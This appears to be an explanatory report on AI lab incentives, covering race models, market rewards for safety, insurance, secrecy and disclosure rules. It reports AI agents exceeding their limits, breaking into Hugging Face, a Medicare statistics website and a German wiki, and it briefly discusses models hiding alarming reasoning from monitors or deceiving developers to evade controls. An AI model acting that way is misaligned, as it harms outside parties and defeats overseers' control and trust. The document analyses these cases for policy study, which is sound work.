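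The argument is mostly about research. Anthropic expects some of the most serious safety problems to appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers without such models could not study those problems. Some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require evidence from them. Anthropic also thinks that a lab has to practise building the latest safety research into real products. It admits that the trade-off is difficult, because a safety-minded lab could speed up the technology it fears.

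The other half of the argument is that leaving would achieve little. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". Lawfare quotes this and agrees that such a pause would accomplish little. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) warned that a company slowing down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the fear that a slowdown by American labs alone would hand the lead to China. Gan's model covers only domestic labs, so it can't settle that point. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other frontier labs verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*.

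Gan doesn't compare staying with leaving, but the paper's tables allow a rough attempt. If one of three labs closes and nobody takes its place, the other two face a 53% risk. If it stays and races like the others, the risk is 75%, unless its safety research helps everyone. Suppose that it does, and that all three labs learn about safety faster as a result:

| Speed of safety learning if the lab stays | Chance of catastrophe | Staying is safer if the chance of replacement is above |
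|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | never |
| 1.25 times | 66% | about 60% |
| 1.5 times | 59% | about 28% |
| 2 times | 44% | always safer |

The last column assumes that a new lab, if one appears, restores the original 75% risk. These results share the weaknesses of Gan's inputs, but they show that the two sides need to argue about whether a lab that left would be replaced and how much it contributes to safety by staying. Even a small contribution can justify staying if the lab would certainly be replaced, but a lab that nobody would replace has to make the whole industry learn much faster, which would be hard for one company to do.

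The contribution is also hard to measure, because the same work can make models both safer and more useful. Anthropic counts training models on human feedback as safety research, but acknowledges a long-running debate over whether it was, since it made the models more profitable too. A discovery that brings in customers and investors also speeds up the race.

The firm may also not remain as careful as it was when it made the argument. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would not push the frontier forward and would release only second-best models. Anthropic later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. It is also hard to show that a careful firm has improved how other firms behave. Dubach (2026) notes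 in *Two Anthropics* that rival labs have adopted similar safety frameworks, but that pressure from regulators could explain this just as well.

The argument also depends on how hard the safety problem is. If it is easy, Anthropic expects its work to matter much less. If it is hard but solvable, research at the frontier could help a great deal, and the case for staying there is strongest. If it is close to impossible, better safety research won't prevent a disaster. The firm would then be most useful for proving the danger and persuading the world to stop building the technology, even though it would still be building and selling it.

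## Does the market also reward safety?

In the race models, a lab gives up speed for safety. Real labs also have customers, and few of them want software that leaks their files or invents legal advice, so some safety work should pay for itself. In a September draft of its prospectus, which the Reuters reporters Wang and Soni read, Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

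A selfish lab has several reasons to take care. Anthropic warns that harmful use of its models could lose it customers and revenue and make it liable for damages, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Staff may also leave. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Losing many such people would be expensive. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, and its sales over the previous year were $6.6 million per employee, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

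Accidents may bring regulation too. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that, about a week after Coxon left, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations. Two members of Congress proposed up to 20 years in prison for developers who break a proposed ban on superintelligence. President Trump rejected new rules, which weakens the threat of regulation.

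New rules would bind every lab, including the careful ones. Public distrust also spreads to careful labs. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. A lab therefore bears only part of the loss from an accident it causes, and shares the benefit of preventing one with its rivals.

### What a safer model is worth to a customer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one of these reasons, that customers will pay for safety. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

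The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides how much more safety training to add, using its own data, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. More safety data make accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. An agency wants the total amount of safety data, k, that minimises

A × b ÷ k^β + λ × k

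The first part is what accidents cost the agency and the second is what the data cost. A measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise, b is how costly accidents are when there is little safety training, β is how quickly training reduces them, and λ is the price of a unit of data. The best amount is

k = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1, a unit of data costs $1,000, and accidents cost an agency $900,000 divided by the number of units it buys. The agency chooses 30 units (the square root of 900). It spends $30,000 on data and loses another $30,000 to accidents.

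Now suppose the provider supplies the first 10 units as part of its model, for a flat subscription fee. Each agency buys only 20 units and saves $10,000. If the two sides bargain equally well, they split the saving, and each agency's fee rises by $5,000. With ten agencies, the provider earns an extra $50,000 for training that saves its customers $100,000. It would do the training if it cost $40,000 but not if it cost $70,000, although the agencies would pay $70,000 between them. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

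Travellers gain nothing in either case, because the chatbot ends up with 30 units of safety data whoever supplies them. The provider makes the chatbot safer only if it supplies more data than the agencies would have chosen themselves. A provider with many customers is more likely to do that, since one round of training serves them all.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others. If ten agencies offer moderately similar services, the model's equations imply that three-quarters of what one agency gains from lower costs is a loss to the other nine. They would make more money together if each bought less safety:

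| Number of agencies | Units each agency buys | Units that would maximise their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 39 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |

In the table, each agency buys less safety when there are ten of them, because each has fewer customers and so less to gain from lower costs. Competition raises safety only compared with what the same agencies would do if they acted as one.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers errors that more training data can reduce, such as offensive replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that extra safety data never make the chatbot less useful. The main version has a single provider, so it can't show how competition between labs would affect the safety of their models. The paper is theoretical and has no data on what businesses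 pay for safer models.

### Harms that the seller does not pay for

A travel agency that uses a chatbot will pay for safety because it suffers when the chatbot misbehaves, but it has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a hacker attack a hospital.

Outsiders harmed by an AI firm have to ask it for compensation. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute and full records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Even if OpenAI had paid in full, the compute would have been worth about 1% of its revenue for that quarter.

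Other victims may never learn whom to ask for compensation. EconoFact, which publishes economists' briefings, notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack or wrote the malware. If victims can prove a lab's involvement in only one in five cases, the lab expects to pay 20 cents per dollar of harm, unless the law makes it pay more than the harm in the proven cases. A purely selfish lab would then refuse any precaution that cost more than a fifth of the harm it prevented.

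Some harms also exceed the value of everything the firm owns, which weakens the threat of damages. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose that a precaution would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and that courts would make the lab pay for the harm up to its full value. The table compares an invented lab worth $20 billion with one worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

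| Harm done by the disaster | Value of the precaution to everyone | Value to owners of the $20 billion lab | Value to owners of the $1.75 trillion lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
| $20 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million | $8.75 billion |

If the precaution cost $1 billion, the small lab would refuse it even if it prevented an expected $100 billion of harm. The large lab would pay $1 billion for it, but not $10 billion. A high valuation therefore gives owners a reason for care that a small lab's owners lack. It is less useful for compensating victims, because most of that $1.75 trillion is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

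Losing customers can be a stronger deterrent than paying damages, but only if customers would actually leave after an accident. If a $10 billion accident drove away all the larger lab's customers, its shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion, and halving the risk would be worth $8.75 billion to them instead of $50 million.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make people more careful when they have too little reason to be careful on their own. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner may not care about that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street pays for every house that burns, so it has good reason to want them all fire-resistant. A company that insured several labs and many of their possible victims would have a similar reason to insist on precautions.

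A lab has little reason to buy enough insurance, though. If any disaster costing more than $20 billion would bankrupt it, coverage above that amount mainly protects the victims, while the lab pays the premiums.

Insurers also struggle to tell careful clients from careless ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which AI models their clients run or whether the controls clients describe exist, so they can't charge careful clients less. The riskiest firms are then the most eager to buy insurance, and any firm can take less care once it is insured. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their clients' precautions.

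Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review which found that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 American states by mid-2026, all for the general liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. Many older policies still cover losses involving AI because they don't mention it. Some new policies written for AI exclude any "black-box" system that the client cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

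The labs have very little insurance. In 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report. Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. OpenAI was considering setting aside some investor money to pay claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors whose books it had copied, five times OpenAI's reported cover. A serious accident could cost far more than that settlement.

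Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the company's insurance may not be enough to cover claims over misuse by others, its models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. For some AI risks, it may not find cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A lab that pays its own claims still has a reason to avoid accidents whose claims it could pay, but no insurer checks its work.

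### How much labs spend on safety

If the market rewards safety well, labs should spend a good deal on it. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company calls this estimate conservative because it put work that helped safety and capability equally in the capability category.

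Gan's imaginary racing labs give 5% of all their compute to safety, which equals about 9% of what they use for research. Anthropic's share in that week was smaller than that of these labs, whose race usually ends in catastrophe. The comparison may be unfair to Anthropic because of how the company counted, and because compute leaves out salaries and some safety research needs many people but few chips.

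The draft prospectus gave no dollar figure. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, but this includes the cost of serving customers, so 6% of it would not be the safety budget. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable share, which makes it hard to say whether 6% is high or low for the industry. We also can't tell from the figure why Anthropic spends the money, and some of it may go to research that its staff think is important but no customer would pay for.

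### What the incidents of 2026 cost

From July 2026, leading labs disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents exceeded the limits set for them. There is little sign that customers or investors punished the companies. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, although its sales levelled off afterwards, according to one weakly sourced report. Investors put more money into the company in November.

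Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months, which thezvi considers slow by the company's standards. He blames models that people liked less than rival models, problems with how one of them retained customers' data, and possibly the season. He doesn't mention the incidents, and the company's share sale was heavily oversubscribed despite them.

These figures could still hide a moderate loss. If the incidents had cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter sales, its revenue would otherwise have grown by about 53% instead of 45%, and outsiders could not have distinguished that gap from ordinary variation. A loss of this size would be even harder to find in the advertising-heavy revenues of Google and Meta. Labs also chose when to disclose the incidents, which makes it hard to compare sales before and after.

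The lack of a visible reaction is roughly what Tsoy's model predicts. The Hugging Face case harmed an outsider, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to demand a discount or go elsewhere. An accident that destroyed customers' own data or killed people might get a very different response.

The clearest commercial harm to OpenAI was lost time. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary. In a close race, even a short delay can cost more than the compensation Hugging Face wanted. But OpenAI chose to pause, and a lab willing to carry on training would have avoided the delay.

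## What does a firm gain by hiding its progress?

A lab's gain from secrecy depends on what it hides and from whom. The lab is often the first to know about an accident, and customers and investors can punish it only for accidents they hear about. It also knows things that nobody would punish it for but that rivals want to learn, such as how it trained its best model.

| What the firm hides | Who would use the information | What the firm loses by revealing it |
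|---|---|---|
| Methods | Rivals and copiers | Part of its lead |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Rivals planning their own research; regulators | Surprise, and some freedom to decide alone what to do with the model |
| Safety findings | Other labs; regulators, courts and critics; sometimes criminals | Sales, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Incidents | Victims, regulators and the public | Compensation, reputation and time |

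A rival that learns a method avoids paying for the failures that came before it. If a lab tries twenty ideas at $50 million each and one works, it has spent $1 billion. A rival that reads about the successful idea can try it for $50 million. Rivals learn which research is worth funding even if they hear only that an unreleased model can do a certain task.

The incentives to hide safety findings are more mixed. If a disaster at any lab would kill everyone, even a selfish lab gains by giving its rivals a technique that makes models easier to control. But it gains nothing by publishing evidence that its own product is dangerous. Some findings could also help people do harm, such as a question that tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison, so a lab has a legitimate reason to fix the fault before describing it.

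A firm deciding whether to report an incident has to guess how likely outsiders are to discover it. Suppose that reporting it immediately would cost a lab $50 million in compensation and lost business, and that hiding it would cost $500 million if outsiders found out later. A purely selfish lab would keep quiet if it thought the chance of discovery was below 10%. If each employee who knows has a 2% chance of telling a journalist, the chance of a leak is just under 10% with five such employees and 64% with fifty.

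In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the hijacking for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than the employees' allegation about executives.

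### Reasons to talk, and to boast

A firm that needs tens of billions of dollars has to give investors some reason to expect progress, but it can do much of this without telling the public. Hiring researchers privately is harder, because they build their reputations on published work and want to know whether a lab is doing anything interesting.

Some customers also want information about the models they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The four that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for describing the data, labour and computing behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This may be because business customers ask more questions, but three of the four companies (IBM, Writer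 and AI21 Labs) are not racing to build the most capable model, so they also have less to hide.

A lab might also claim a lead to discourage its rivals, since a company that believes it is hopelessly behind in a patent race may give up. But a lab that is losing has just as much reason to claim a lead, so rivals have little reason to believe the claim without evidence, such as a product or a test score.

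Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish their models' test scores, but that no company adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with its training data. A model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory. A lab can therefore publish a flattering score while withholding what others would need to check it.

A company that admits its model hacked a technology firm also tells customers that the model is very capable. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked the victim for "the partnership". Timnit Gebru, who directs an AI research institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and said that it underplayed the seriousness of the incident, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Such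 an admission can still be true, and it would be counterproductive if critics' suspicion led labs to disclose nothing.

### From GPT-4 to the transparency index

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did say that GPT-4 was a transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Google researchers had published that design in 2017, so OpenAI was building on a rival's open research while keeping its own improvements secret.

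Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. The technical details would have been of little use to an ordinary criminal, who could not afford to train such a model, but they would have helped other labs. If faster rivals make the race more dangerous, withholding the details from them is a safety measure, but a company that cared only about profit would withhold them too.

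Whom a firm is willing to tell is evidence of why it hides its progress. A firm that worries only about rivals and criminals can still inform an auditor who promises to keep the secret. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Anthropic similarly showed METR internal data in 2026 and then redacted much of it from the published assessment. If a firm won't tell even a trustworthy auditor, it is probably trying to avoid embarrassment or regulation.

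Google tightened its rules for publishing AI research in 2025. Seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, told the Financial Times that research papers faced stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and one researcher could not imagine it releasing the transformer papers now, according to the same reporting, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

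When a firm waits six months to publish a method, it seems to have a commercial motive. A dangerous method will usually still be dangerous six months later, but rivals may have found it by then, so the firm gains less by keeping it secret. The exception is a security flaw, which somebody can repair during the wait.

DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. There is no obvious safety reason for a firm to hide its own product's poor performance. The decision to withhold the research on OpenAI is more puzzling, because a ruthless competitor would want to publish it. Google may have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix the faults, or feared that OpenAI would retaliate. The account of what DeepMind withheld comes from one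 newspaper's sources.

In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025). Google may have been unwilling to hold back the model until the report was ready. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for the delay, because the model was already available.

The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026.

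The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers replaced many of their questions and demanded more useful answers. But other evidence does suggest that companies became less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024.

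Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. According to Stanford HAI, xAI also disclosed nothing about its training data, the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did and more, except for a reward scheme for people who report flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

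Firms may also leave some of these gaps to avoid lawsuits. A list of training data would help competitors, but it would also help authors and publishers decide whether to sue. Anthropic settled one such copyright suit for $1.5 billion. A company may therefore cite safety or competition when its main concern is being sued.

Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it cares about being open, and less on industry-wide pressures. Yet five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the table. They suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one, which seems to be a shared incentive.

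Labs have become more willing to publish their plans. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A framework describes what a company intends to do, and publishing one reveals much less than publishing a training method. Outsiders still struggle to get answers to specific questions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on safety, including how well they share information, and gave none an A in any category. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

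### Copying a model by questioning it

Even if a lab publishes nothing, other companies can learn from the answers it sells. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives its model some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost, without access to the stronger model's design or weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

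In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At a hypothetical price of three cents each, 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000. Both accusations come from companies that would benefit from restrictions on the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. Anthropic used its accusation to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips.

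The threat gives labs a reason to hide more of what their models produce. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and kept the full text to itself. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring is a serious safety reason, because a model trained to make its reasoning presentable might learn to leave out the thoughts that would alarm a monitor. But OpenAI could have avoided such training and still let vetted researchers read the full reasoning.

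Anthropic also warns that a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards. That concern alone would not explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, even safe ones. The concern may be sincere, but the terms also protect the companies' business.

Hiding progress from customers also doesn't prevent theft by insiders. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that spies might get jobs there under false identities or pressure its employees, according to CBS News. Protecting a model's weights matters for safety because a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

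### The Medicare breach

In a June 2026 test, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and some non-public statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

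| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

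OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days, then found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. The delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew of a break-in that the website's owner had not noticed. The agency shut the site less than six days after the email arrived, even though nobody read the message for a day and a half. If OpenAI had sent it on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the site would have closed about four weeks earlier.

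Safety is a good reason not to tell the public about such a flaw until someone has repaired it, and also a good reason to tell the owner immediately. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different explanation at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

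He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff on the other side, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That would explain why the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, but not why it took a month to send. When an agent later broke into a system in New South Wales, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours. This shows that fast notification was possible, but it doesn't explain the earlier delay, because by then OpenAI had better monitoring and had already faced an outcry over how long it took to report the Medicare breach.

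A commercial motive is plausible. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. In the earlier example, a selfish lab this unlikely to be found out would have kept quiet for good. OpenAI did eventually come forward, which counts against the most cynical reading, though after the wiki leak it had reason to doubt it could keep its secrets. The released documents don't show what its managers discussed in August.

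Officials also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Australians learned of the breach later that month from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

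Finding incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said in October that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 processors. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations. A lab that never looked would have saved the money and had no incidents to report, so a long list of admitted incidents may partly reflect a more thorough search. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites, but outsiders can't tell how its search compares with OpenAI's.

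### What the law makes firms disclose

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Several laws now require disclosure, but most are meant for larger disasters.

| Rules | What the firm must disclose, and to whom | When | What it can keep secret |
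|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. To the state: critical incidents, and summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use | Model reports by the time of release; incidents within 15 days of discovery; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Methods, trade secrets and lesser incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same, to the public and New York State | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Broadly the same |
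| EU rules for general-purpose models | To the public: a summary of training data. To the EU's AI Office: notice of the largest models, their serious incidents and, on request, technical documents | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | The technical documents, which the AI Office must keep confidential |
| US securities law, for listed companies | To investors: financial results, major risks and certain important events | In the prospectus and in quarterly and annual reports; some events within four business days | Facts that no rule requires it to disclose, if its silence does not make another statement misleading |

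The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the most relevant to the American labs. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

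A critical safety incident under SB 53 means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
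- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it to California unless the agent also deceived the company in the way the last item describes. The 15 days also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so the rule doesn't make developers search their records.

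A developer sends any required report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass it on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Brookings notes that the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter. If that fine were added to the $500 million cost of discovery in the earlier example, silence would pay when the chance of discovery was below 9.98%, instead of below 10%.

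SB 53 also protects some employees from being punished or gagged by their lab if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect them if they talk to journalists, which is how the public learned about the wiki.

The capabilities of unreleased models are the easiest thing to keep from the public. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. While a lab uses a model only internally, it sends the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks it has assessed. The EU's rules apply mainly to models on the European market, so it is less clear what they require for a model that never leaves the lab.

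In Europe, a voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines that would cover more incidents. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They scored slightly higher on the transparency index than other companies, but they may have been more open before they signed.

Securities law now applies to Anthropic as well as to the listed owners of Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI does not have to file regular public reports, but it must not defraud its private investors. A listed company must report a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That rule would not normally cover an attack by the company's agents on somebody else's systems.

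Materiality is a poor guide to what people other than investors need to know. Hugging Face's demand for $100 million of compute would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, so a lab of that size could treat a similar claim as too small to report. The rule could also miss evidence that a model had become more likely to kill everyone. If Miller is right that investors leave extinction out of their valuations, such evidence might not change what they would pay for the shares. Lawyers would probably still advise the company to disclose it, because it could bring regulation or lost sales, which investors do care about.

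## Does hidden progress make the race more dangerous?

Secrecy often benefits a single lab, but it is harder to tell whether it makes the race between labs more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about capabilities usually take more risk, so secrecy looks safer. But in a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's unreleased AI. Li Gan finds that labs would stop racing if each published every discovery immediately.

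These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of secrets. A lab can hide its progress, its methods, or whether it is keeping a promise to slow down.

### Knowing how close the rival is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the Armstrong model. The Centre for the Governance of AI published an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information.

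As before, a competitor's performance is its capability minus its level of safety, but the better of the two performers no longer wins for certain. A competitor's chance of winning is

e^(m × own performance) ÷ (e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance))

The number m measures the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, each firm is equally likely to win. As m rises, a small lead becomes more likely to decide the race. The Armstrong model is the extreme case, in which any lead is enough to win.

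With both capabilities public and an enmity of 0.9, the equations give:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Risk of disaster if capabilities are equal | Risk if capabilities are 1 point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 77% | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% | 4% |

As in the Armstrong model, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. But here, competitors who discover that they are level cut safety only if the race is decisive enough, and a wide gap still leaves some danger, mostly because the laggard might win by luck.

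When each side knows only its own capability, neither can tell which situation it is in. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, publishing them makes the race more dangerous if decisiveness is above 6 and safer if it is below. The race is still safest if neither side knows even its own capability, but a lab can hardly avoid finding out how good its own models are.

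Emery and colleagues suggest that the race to build advanced AI is more decisive if progress comes from running known methods on more chips, and less so if researchers are still searching for the right algorithm. How decisive it is can also change as the finish gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, secrecy and spending both increased. Openness about progress may therefore be safest early in the race, when it also matters least.

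Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Cold War to show how ignorance can cause a race. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, the United States had built 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. But the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, after the United States had discovered its mistake, so ignorance can't have been the only cause. They use the launch of Sputnik as an example of the opposite effect, because it showed the United States that its rival was close and made it hurry.

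### Keeping to a slower pace

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. The firms in its model know they are in a race, but each needs to know whether the other will slow down.

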